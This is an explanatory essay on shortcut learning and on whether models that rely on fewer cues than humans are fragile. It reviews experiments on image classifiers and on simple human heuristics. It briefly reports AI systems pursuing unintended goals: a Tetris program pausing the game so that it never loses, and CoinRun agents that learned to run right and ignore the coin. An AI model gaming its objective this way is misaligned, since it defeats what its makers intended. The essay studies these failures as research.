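# When a Model Relies on Fewer Cues than Humans Do: Alignment or Fragility?

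## Cues, sufficient subsets and distribution shift

A machine-learning classifier learns to sort inputs, such as photographs, from examples that people have labelled. The labels supply the right answer but no method for reaching it. A classifier that learns to name birds might rely on the bird's shape, its plumage or the scenery behind it, since each would often give the right name. People tend to use several of these cues together. Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that matches people's answers while using only some of their cues. Some see a warning that the model will fail when conditions change, some see ordinary efficiency, and others think the number of cues is not what matters.

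Birds are a convenient case because birdwatchers have written down what they look at. In All About Birds' *Building Skills*, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology teaches beginners four keys: size and shape, colour pattern, behaviour, and habitat. None of them works every time. The Evening Grosbeak and the American Goldfinch, an example from All About Birds' *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009), are both yellow, black and white but differ in size. The Great Crested Flycatcher and the Western Kingbird are both medium-sized with yellow bellies, but habitat helps separate them because the flycatcher keeps to woods and the kingbird hunts in open country. Habitat can also mislead, because the killdeer is a plover but often turns up far from water, on lawns and in parking lots.

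A classifier trained on photographs has most of the same evidence available, but its test score may not show which part it uses. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They then trained two copies of a standard image network for a single pass through the data. One learned to minimise its average error, and the other to minimise its error on whichever combination of bird and background had the highest error. On test images weighted to match the training mix, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.8% and 93.2%. But their *worst-group accuracy*, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where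 a model does worst, was 6.7% for the ordinary network and 86.0% for the other. Longer training in the ordinary way raised average accuracy to 97.3% but worst-group accuracy to only 60.0%.

Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, so a misleading pattern in one is also in the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout can't show which of the three rules it learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

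D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use "underspecification" for the general problem that one training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments on images, medical records and text, models that differed only in the random seed at the start of training behaved differently on stress tests. The researchers distinguish this from a harder case, in which a model must use misleading evidence to get the best possible score on the training data, so choosing the model with the highest test score makes the problem worse. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected.

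### Terms

A *cue* is a property of the input, such as an object's shape, texture or background, that helps predict the answer. Many papers use the term "feature" instead.

A *minimal sufficient subset* is a set of cues that is enough to solve the task on the training data, but is no longer enough if any cue is removed. A similar idea applies to single images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked pixels step by step until they had a minimal set on which a network still gave its original answer with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. Such sets depend on how "enough" is defined, and there can be many of them. When Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that best supported one network's answers, that network's accuracy on the fragments was 94.8%, while the accuracy of a second network, which differed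 only in its random starting point, was 25.8%.

*Redundancy* means having several cues that each carry the answer, so that one can fail without the decision failing. A model can lack redundancy even when its training data has it. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which colour, shape and other properties always varied together, so that any one of them was enough for a perfect score. They then tested the trained networks on images in which the cues disagreed. On simple geometric figures, two of the three network designs followed colour almost every time and did no better than chance when scored by any other cue. This reliance on a single cue fits simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple functions.

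A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For the bird classifier, this might be a new region, a different camera or a dry summer. A *shortcut* is a cue that works on the training data but fails under a shift that people handle easily.

That definition depends on human judgement, and so do the alternatives. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) start from the task. Someone decides which properties are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the answer and another property counts as spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. They accept that the same cue can therefore be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant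 and the bird would not. They also trace spurious correlations to two sources. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures.

A *stable cue* is one whose relation to the answer stays the same across the conditions of interest. Ducks have webbed feet in both a marsh and a car park, but they are near water only in the marsh. Stability is relative to a range of conditions that someone has to choose. Whether a cue is stable is also separate from whether people use it. Habitat, for example, is one of the birdwatcher's four keys but is not very stable.

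### Present, encoded and used

Plumage is *present* in the data if the photographs show it and it helps predict the species. A model *encodes* plumage if an observer could work out the bird's colours from the model's internal activity. The model *uses* plumage if its answer depends on this encoded information. *Reliance* is the degree of that dependence, so claims about how many cues a model relies on are claims about use.

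Researchers commonly look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. A successful probe may have picked up only a correlate of the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and later stages of the network may never use the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend changing or removing the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

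In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black squares and rectangles. At each layer, they probed the activity at the objects' positions for the total count, and they copied that activity from a run on one picture into a run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activity did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying could change the answer. This is one network on artificial pictures, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary. The result still shows that a network can encode information without using it, and that activity can affect the answer even where a probe decodes it poorly. A bird classifier could therefore encode shape, plumage and background in full but decide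 by background alone.

### Two ways of differing from people

A classifier that goes by background alone uses only one of the cues a birdwatcher uses, so its cues are a subset of the human ones. A classifier can also use cues that people do not, either because they cannot see them or because it would not occur to them to look. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token that a radiologist can also see on the X-ray, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

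Whether having fewer cues makes a model fragile is a question about models that use a subset of human cues, but much of the evidence mixes having few cues with having strange ones. Carter and colleagues, for example, reduced images to 5% of their pixels. Four people classified 19.2% of these fragments correctly, where guessing would give 10%, while networks scored about as well on such fragments as on whole pictures. Part of the networks' score is built in, because the procedure selects pixels that suit the network, but new networks trained only on fragments also reached 92% to 95% on fragments of unseen images. The networks needed very little of the picture, and people could make little sense of the part they needed. If such a network later failed in use, this experiment would not show whether the cause was too few cues or strange ones.

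It is also somewhat unclear which cues belong in the human set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical human labeller who might use only the bird's own features, while the Cornell guides also teach habitat. Both are probably right for different tasks, since a bird in a sharp photograph is easier to identify than a brown shape in a hedge. Whether a model uses fewer cues than humans also depends on how we count them. Cornell treats size and shape as a single key, where an anatomist might find a dozen cues and a pixel-masking method finds thousands.

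### Three meanings of "alignment"

"Aligned with humans" can mean that a model gives the same answers as humans, uses the same cues, or pursues the goal its makers intended. A model can do one of these without doing another.

The background classifier gives the same answers as a person on ordinary photographs, but this does not show that it uses the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with an anecdote from animal research. Experimenters were surprised when rats in a maze appeared to tell subtle colours apart, because rats see colour poorly, but the rats were telling the paints apart by smell.

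Matching human cues does not guarantee that a model meets the intended goal either. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and came to favour men. If the recruiters had weighed gender in those decisions, a model that did the same would match their cues but miss the aim of finding good candidates. The intended goal can even require departing from human practice. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues note, the goal may be to do better than people. In AI safety research, "alignment" mostly means pursuing the intended goals, and the typical failure is a system that follows the letter of its instructions but not their intent, like the Tetris program that paused the game so that it would never lose.

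A model that uses only some of the cues humans use, and no others, is aligned with people in one respect. But a person can switch to another cue when the one they rely on most fails, and the model may not have another.

### Three cues and two shifts

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and three cues, A, B and C, each point to the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. One model uses cue A alone. Another takes a majority vote of all three, so it is right whenever at least two cues are right. The chance of that is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%.

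If cue A becomes noise and is right only half the time, the accuracy of the model that uses only A falls to 50%. The vote is still correct when B and C are both right (81% of cases). When B and C disagree (18%), A breaks the tie correctly half the time, adding 9 points for a total accuracy of 90%.

In a different shift, A stays 90% accurate while B and C reverse and become only 10% accurate. The model that uses A is still right 90% of the time. The vote is right if A and at least one reversed cue are right (0.9 × 0.19), or if A is wrong and both reversed cues are right (0.1 × 0.01), so its accuracy is 17.2%.

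| Condition | Cue A alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 90% | 97.2% |
| A turns to noise | 50% | 90% |
| B and C reverse | 90% | 17.2% |

At a 90% standard, each cue alone is a minimal sufficient subset, but at a 97% standard only the three together are. In the noise case, a model that used B alone would also have scored 90%, so the vote helps only someone who does not know in advance which cue will fail. It helps less if the errors are not independent, and not at all if the three cues always err together. In the images of Sagawa and colleagues that pair a bird with the wrong scenery, the background always indicates the wrong class, so reversal is less contrived than it may look.

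Marty and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their bird example. A model that uses every cue, including hints about the photo's location, has the lowest error on the training distribution but can still fail somewhere new. Two other models use fewer cues. The one that uses only the background is simple and fails under shift, while the one that uses only the bird's own features generalises.

So both answers are possible, and we cannot tell from the arithmetic which shifts real models will meet. People hold four views on the question. Some argue that a model that relies on a single easy cue is fragile, because it has no fallback when that cue fails. Others reply that a good learner should ignore evidence that adds nothing or adds noise. A third group asks whether the cues a model relies on keep their relation to the answer when conditions change, and considers the number of cues irrelevant.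 A fourth group takes human cue use as the standard, arguing that people already cope with many of the shifts that matter and can more easily check a decision based on evidence they recognise.

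## The case that few cues means fragility

Those who think relying on few cues makes a model fragile point out that training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it can learn any cue that separates the classes in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on and fails on a cow at the beach. They argue that bigger datasets don't solve this because many such correlations exist in the world and don't result from a shortage of pictures. They also note that the network does generalise, using the cue it learned, but becomes insensitive to other cues.

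Learning grass first wouldn't matter much if the network went on to learn the cow, so the argument also depends on training more or less stopping once one cue is enough. Geirhos and colleagues connect this to cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classifiers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, connect it to simplicity bias, and argue that the bias can be so strong that harder cues have no effect on the network's answer. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for every bear except polar bears, while shape is almost perfect but harder to compute. A network that had learned only colour would get polar bears wrong with high confidence, because it would have no second cue to lower that confidence.

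Geirhos and colleagues note that something similar happens in animals. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light means food, it sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well. Psychologists call this the blocking effect.

### How one cue crowds out the rest

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Training lowers this loss in small steps, and the gradient determines how far each weight moves in a step. In a simple two-class model, the size of the gradient on a cue's weight from one training example is the cue's value times the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. That probability starts at about a half and falls as the model's score in favour of the right label, its *margin*, grows. It is 0.7% at a margin of 5 and 0.005% at a margin of 10, whichever cue produced the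 margin. So if an easy cue has already brought an example to a margin of 10, that example contributes almost nothing to learning a harder cue.

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how lopsided the result can be. The label y is +1 or −1, and every input consists of two numbers, ya and yb, where a and b are positive and unequal. Both cues are perfect, since the sign of either one gives the label. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts the sign of w₁ya + w₂yb, so its margin on every example is w₁a + w₂b.

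Infinitely many weights get every answer right. Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves toward one particular direction among them, the *max-margin* solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here it is

w₁ = a / (a² + b²) and w₂ = b / (a² + b²).

The weights are proportional to (a, b), so the two cues contribute to the margin in proportion to a² and b². If a = 10b, the first cue supplies 100/101 of the margin.

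If the first cue flips, so that it points to the wrong label, the margin becomes −99/101 and every answer is wrong, although the second cue is still perfect. If the second cue flips instead, every answer stays right. If the first cue disappears, the model still gets every answer right using the second, but its margin falls from 1 to 0.01, and a little noise would swamp it. The model therefore does have something to fall back on, though it is very weak.

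Without the first cue, the second would have supplied the whole margin, but its share shrinks as the first gets stronger. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines starvation by this relationship. One cue starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this occurs in a simplified network with two coupled cues of unequal strength. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where the more frequent cue in a class slows the learning of the less frequent one.

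They also trained a small network to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

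In these examples the dominant cue is as reliable as the one it displaces, so relying on it does no harm until conditions change. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins can also favour a less reliable cue. Each of their inputs had 300 numbers. One always gave the label, another was ten times as large but matched the label only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples and tested it on data where the large cue matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier scored 100% on the training data and under 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. A classifier that used only the perfect cue would have scored 100% on both.

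The classifier got the misleading 10% of its training examples right by fitting their noise. Relying on the large cue and using noise to fit its exceptions takes smaller weights than using the small cue that is always right. Puli and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins causes this reliance on the large cue. They proved that, in the same setting, a classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the small cue.

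The size of a cue can depend on an arbitrary choice of units, since a length is ten times as large a number in millimetres as in centimetres. An engineer can remove this effect from a table of numbers by rescaling the columns, but this is harder to do for the bird and the background in a photograph.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on images, using two cues of clearly different difficulty. They made 50,000 training pictures, each joining a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, both standard datasets. Every picture in one class combined a zero with a car, and every picture in the other combined a one with a truck. The digit is the easy cue, but the photograph would have been enough too, since a network trained only on the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

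They trained four well-known image networks on the joined pictures. To find out which half the networks relied on, they replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture, which removed that half's information about the class. The scores below measure how well a network ranks pictures of one class above pictures of the other, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance.

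| Network | Unchanged | Photograph shuffled | Digit shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Other pairs of digits and objects gave nearly the same scores. Shuffling the digits puts them in conflict with the photographs about half the time, so a drop in accuracy alone would show only that the digit is the dominant cue. The ranking score can also show whether the photograph has any influence, because after the shuffle many pairs of pictures from opposite classes carry the same digit. Even a slight influence from the photograph would have put those pairs in the right order and lifted the score well above 0.50. So these networks relied on the dominant cue even more heavily than the linear classifier in the hand-worked example, which got a hundredth of its margin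 from the weaker cue.

Shuffling the photographs also left the networks' confidence unchanged. They labeled a car under the digit one "truck" as confidently as they labeled a real truck. A safeguard triggered by falling confidence would therefore have missed these errors. The researchers also found that making the same small change to the pixels of every picture ruined DenseNet121's performance. Over 99% of that change fell on the digit.

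The researchers made the contrast sharper with synthetic data. When they gave a network one easy cue and 249 hard ones, all perfectly predictive, it relied on the easy one alone. In another dataset, the easy cue was right only 95% of the time, while each hard cue was always right. Networks trained on this dataset reached between 94% and 95% accuracy on test data from the same source. When the researchers removed the easy cue, the same networks learned the hard cues and reached 100%. This is probably their most important result for the fragility argument, because the narrow reliance reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift.

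Shah and colleagues then tried the usual remedies. On synthetic data, other optimisers, other activation functions, dropout and different scales of random starting weights made no difference. Averaging several independently trained networks helped a little when there were several easy cues to combine, but the combined model still did not respond to any of the hard ones. The same was true of adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to fool it. They do not rule out that some other change to training could work.

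A later experiment in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten digits and all ten kinds of photograph, always pairing each digit with the same kind. The network again relied mainly on the digits, so the effect does not depend on having just two classes.

### Which cue a network ends up with

If training tends to settle on one cue, it matters which one. In the experiment by Scimeca and colleagues, colour, shape and other properties always varied together. The design comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to see whether a person can switch sorting rules. The networks' order of preference among the cues was largely the same across three quite different network designs and ten random starting points. On geometric figures, colour came first. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on scale instead,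 so they could learn lower-ranked cues when the easier one was unavailable.

On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No cue dominated as much as colour had, and the three together did not account for the networks' perfect scores, so the networks had also learned some unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the length of each cue's shortest description. Many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

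The card test holds reliability equal. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied it in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguished a cue's *predictivity*, how often it gives the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two noisy cues, scaled one up to make it more available, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the larger one. With enough of a size advantage, they relied more on the larger cue even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger cue.

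Linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Roughly, a linear network can only add up weighted cues, so if a noisy cue becomes ten times as large, its best weight becomes a tenth as large and the change cancels out. A hidden ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A large cue has more effect on which units are active, so its size affects the shape of the function the network learns as well as the weights.

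This is consistent with the hand-worked example, where a linear classifier favoured the larger cue. Both cues in that example were perfect, so many sets of weights predicted the label equally well, and the preference for small weights determined which set the classifier learned. With noisy cues whose classes overlap, one set of weights predicts the label best.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of size and class separation. Separation is the distance of a class's average from the dividing line, in units of the noise. It is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the 85% cue needs to be only about 1.24 times as large as the other to dominate, and in the experiment on depth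 it was 64 times as large. The derivation assumes very little noise and approximates the network's behaviour, so the 1.24 figure suggests the direction of the effect but doesn't predict how real networks will behave.

In pictures, a cue's size can mean the number of pixels it covers. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a standard image network favoured whichever shape was larger. They then returned to the birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or taking out its colour all raised accuracy on those pictures. So networks may classify birds by background partly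 because the background covers more of the picture.

### When the dropped cue was the goal

A missing cue leads a classifier to assign wrong labels, but it can lead a system that acts to competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

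An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, an agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Even that small difference may exist only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly in a new setting. The CoinRun agent kept all its skill, which they consider more dangerous because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin, but always going right earned just as much during training.

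They also examined the agent's two parts, a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

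In a maze version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. Nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape was the goal, so whether this choice counts as a mistake depends on what the agent's makers wanted.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. So the agents could learn about the coin, and had failed to only because nothing in the original training levels required it. But someone has to know which two things coincide before they can vary them separately, and that is easier to know in a video game than in most other settings.

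### Findings from 2026

Most of this evidence is from before 2025, and much of it comes from small networks trained from scratch on one task. Later studies examined how reliable an easy cue must be before a model relies mainly on it, and whether the lost cues can be recovered.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different texture for each of the ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object. In one set of experiments, they left pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' output. The networks included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which were trained on very large image collections. The table gives averages over seven kinds of input to the classifier, including raw pixels.

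| Texture matches object in training | Correct when the two conflict | Answers by texture when the two conflict | Correct with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The last column is the most direct test of whether a model can use other cues when the texture is removed. Classifiers trained on images where the texture always matched were right 35.6% of the time without it. This is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but far below the 65.9% reached by classifiers trained with an uninformative texture. When the texture had matched in 75% of the training images, accuracy without it was 62.7%, only about three points below that baseline. In this set-up, then, training with a good but imperfect cue barely reduced the classifiers' ability to use other cues.

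Networks that Park and colleagues trained from scratch did worse. When the texture matched 75% of the time from the start of training, the networks classified images by texture in 74.7% of conflicts. Starting with an uninformative texture reduced this to 6.8%, but it rose to 82.7% after one further pass through data in which the texture was highly predictive, and to 100% after 48 passes. A developer who trains a model on varied data and then fine-tunes it on a narrow dataset could lose the benefit of the variety in the same way.

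In a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) changed the training procedure to push networks, over successive rounds, toward information they would otherwise leave out. Probes recovered substantially more CIFAR information from the middle layers of networks from late rounds than from early ones. A probe shows only that a network encodes something, but ordinary training had evidently left useful information unlearned. In a further image test, however, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random starting points. A different method did help on images, but Yunis found no significant gain from several methods for language models.

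It is also unclear whether newer network designs are less prone to the problem. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older multi-layer networks. The task was to learn whether a hidden selection of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which gets harder as the string gets longer. The transformers coped better with noisy cues but had more trouble learning complex cues, even highly predictive ones. The two designs also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison is rough.

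Paren lists at least six definitions of a "simple" cue from earlier work, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary, the length of the shortest description, and how well a probe can read the cue before training. The choice matters because if "simple" only meant "whatever networks learn first", the claim that networks learn simple cues first would be true by definition. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem in their synthetic data by ranking the cues before training, but there is no agreed ranking for cues in natural photographs.

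### The objection that the tests are rigged

A sceptic could say that all of these researchers designed their experiments so that the networks would fail. They added a very easy cue, trained networks that had no reason to avoid it, and then changed the images so that the cue no longer predicted the right answer. Ordinary photographs do not contain a digit that gives away the answer.

The researchers showed that ordinary training can leave a network relying on one cue when others are available, learnable and equally good or better, and that this happens across many network designs and persists despite most of the standard remedies. The objection has some merit, but it does not affect this main finding, which is about what happens during training, before any cue is broken. The researchers broke the cue to find out which one the network was using.

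Some of the failures also occurred without a test designed to cause them. The pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe a language model, BERT, that did well on a test of reasoning about arguments partly by detecting words such as "not". Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed these cues from the test. But this collection of failures leaves out models that relied on one cue and were never used where it failed, so we cannot tell from it how common the harm is.

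We cannot learn this from the constructed datasets either, because their designers chose how reliable the easy cue would be in training and how often it would fail afterwards. In the joined pictures, the digit always indicated the correct label in training and was useless or misleading in the test. Few natural cues are that reliable or fail that completely, and the results of Park and colleagues suggest that the difference between a perfect cue and a merely good one can be large. They say that their benchmark is not evidence about natural shortcuts in photographs. Shah and colleagues likewise only conjecture that their results hold more widely.

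Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP, a family of larger models trained to match images with text, and then fine-tuned the models on various tasks. Models with a weaker bias resisted adversarial attacks better, as the fragility argument predicts. But contrary to that argument, models with a stronger bias were more accurate under ordinary distribution shifts, including on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs.

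## The case that ignoring cues is sound inference

A forecaster who ignores a cue loses the information in it, but doesn't have to estimate its weight. With a small sample, that estimate can be badly wrong. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues therefore argue that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), call these *less-is-more effects*. They argue that even if gathering information and computing took no effort, there would usually be a point beyond which more of either made predictions worse. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of rules of thumb, which is that they save effort and lose only a little accuracy.

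### Take-the-best

Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The cues are yes-or-no facts about each city. A cue's *validity* is R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gave on past pairs in which the two cities differed on it. If they differed in four pairs and the cue pointed to the larger city in three, its validity is 75%. The rule has three steps:

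1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

If the cities don't differ on any cue, the rule guesses. Here is an invented pair of cities with four cues:

| Cue | Validity | Northport | Southbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 90% | No | No |
| Top-division football team | 85% | Yes | No |
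| University | 75% | No | Yes |
| Intercity rail station | 70% | No | Yes |

Neither city is a capital, so take-the-best moves on to football and chooses Northport without checking the university or the station. *Tallying*, another simple rule, counts the cues favoring each city and chooses Southbridge by two to one.

If the cues err independently, Southbridge is the better choice. A validity of 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1 for Northport. The university (3 to 1) and the station (7 to 3) together give odds of 7 to 1 for Southbridge, so Southbridge has a 55% chance of being larger. But universities and stations often go together. If the station added no information to the university, the odds for Southbridge would be only 3 to 1, and Northport would have a 65% chance of being larger. So the best answer depends on how the cues overlap, and a forecaster has to either estimate the overlap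 from past cities or ignore it, as take-the-best does.

Ignoring cues doesn't reduce accuracy under some conditions. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a proof that take-the-best is optimal if the cues err independently and each cue's odds exceed the combined odds of all the cues below it. The invented cities don't meet the second condition, because one cue has odds of 5.7 and the cues below it have combined odds of 7.

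### Contests with regression

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison of take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 real datasets. Multiple regression gives each cue the weight that best fits the training data. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest.

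| Method | Cues looked up per decision | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression fitted the training data best but came last on new pairs. The differences were small, but decision theorists who heard about the contest had typically guessed that take-the-best would finish 5 to 10 points behind.

Other researchers then compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other flexible methods on the city task. The flexible methods seemed to do better once the training set included more than 40% of the cities, but the test had included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

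Take-the-best doesn't always beat regression. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), reanalysed one of the 20 datasets, in which the task is to say which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best beat regression after 20 training pairs, but regression won after 100. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019), compared a probabilistic version of the rule with logistic regression on four datasets. The probabilistic version won on three, but on the fourth, a larger dataset about cars' fuel mileage, it won only with the smallest training set.

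Take-the-best also differs from the networks in the previous section because it stores a ranking of all the cues, and if the two cities are tied on the top cue, it moves to the next. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits joined to photographs had no other cue to fall back on when the digit became uninformative. But take-the-best stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, so it has no protection against a top cue that has started to point the wrong way.

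The order of the cues matters too. A rule called minimalist works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. It is generally less accurate, as *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* points out, and the gap grows as the cues differ more in validity. So the success of take-the-best depends on picking a good cue as well as on ignoring the others. Hermann and colleagues found that a network can pick a cue because it is easy to extract, even when another is more predictive, and the contests don't support ignoring the other cues in that case.

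### Bias and variance

To explain why a rule that ignores information can win, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit a method to each of many training samples from the same source, its *bias* is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Its *variance* measures how much the predictions scatter around their average. The noise is whatever no method could predict.

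They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 observations. The more flexible curves always fitted the sample better, but a moderately flexible one, a degree-4 polynomial, predicted new observations best. They then invented a place where the true temperature curve was a degree-3 polynomial. There, a degree-2 polynomial made better predictions than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve's shape.

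The same trade-off applies to a single cue. Suppose a cue has a variance of 1, is unrelated to the others, and has a true weight of w. Dropping it sets its weight to zero, which adds an error of w² from bias. Keeping it means estimating w from n examples, which adds an error of about σ²/n from variance, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Dropping the cue is therefore better when n is below σ²/w², which is 25 examples if w = 0.2 and σ = 1. The threshold is higher for a cue that overlaps with others, because its weight is harder to estimate and the others already carry part of its information.

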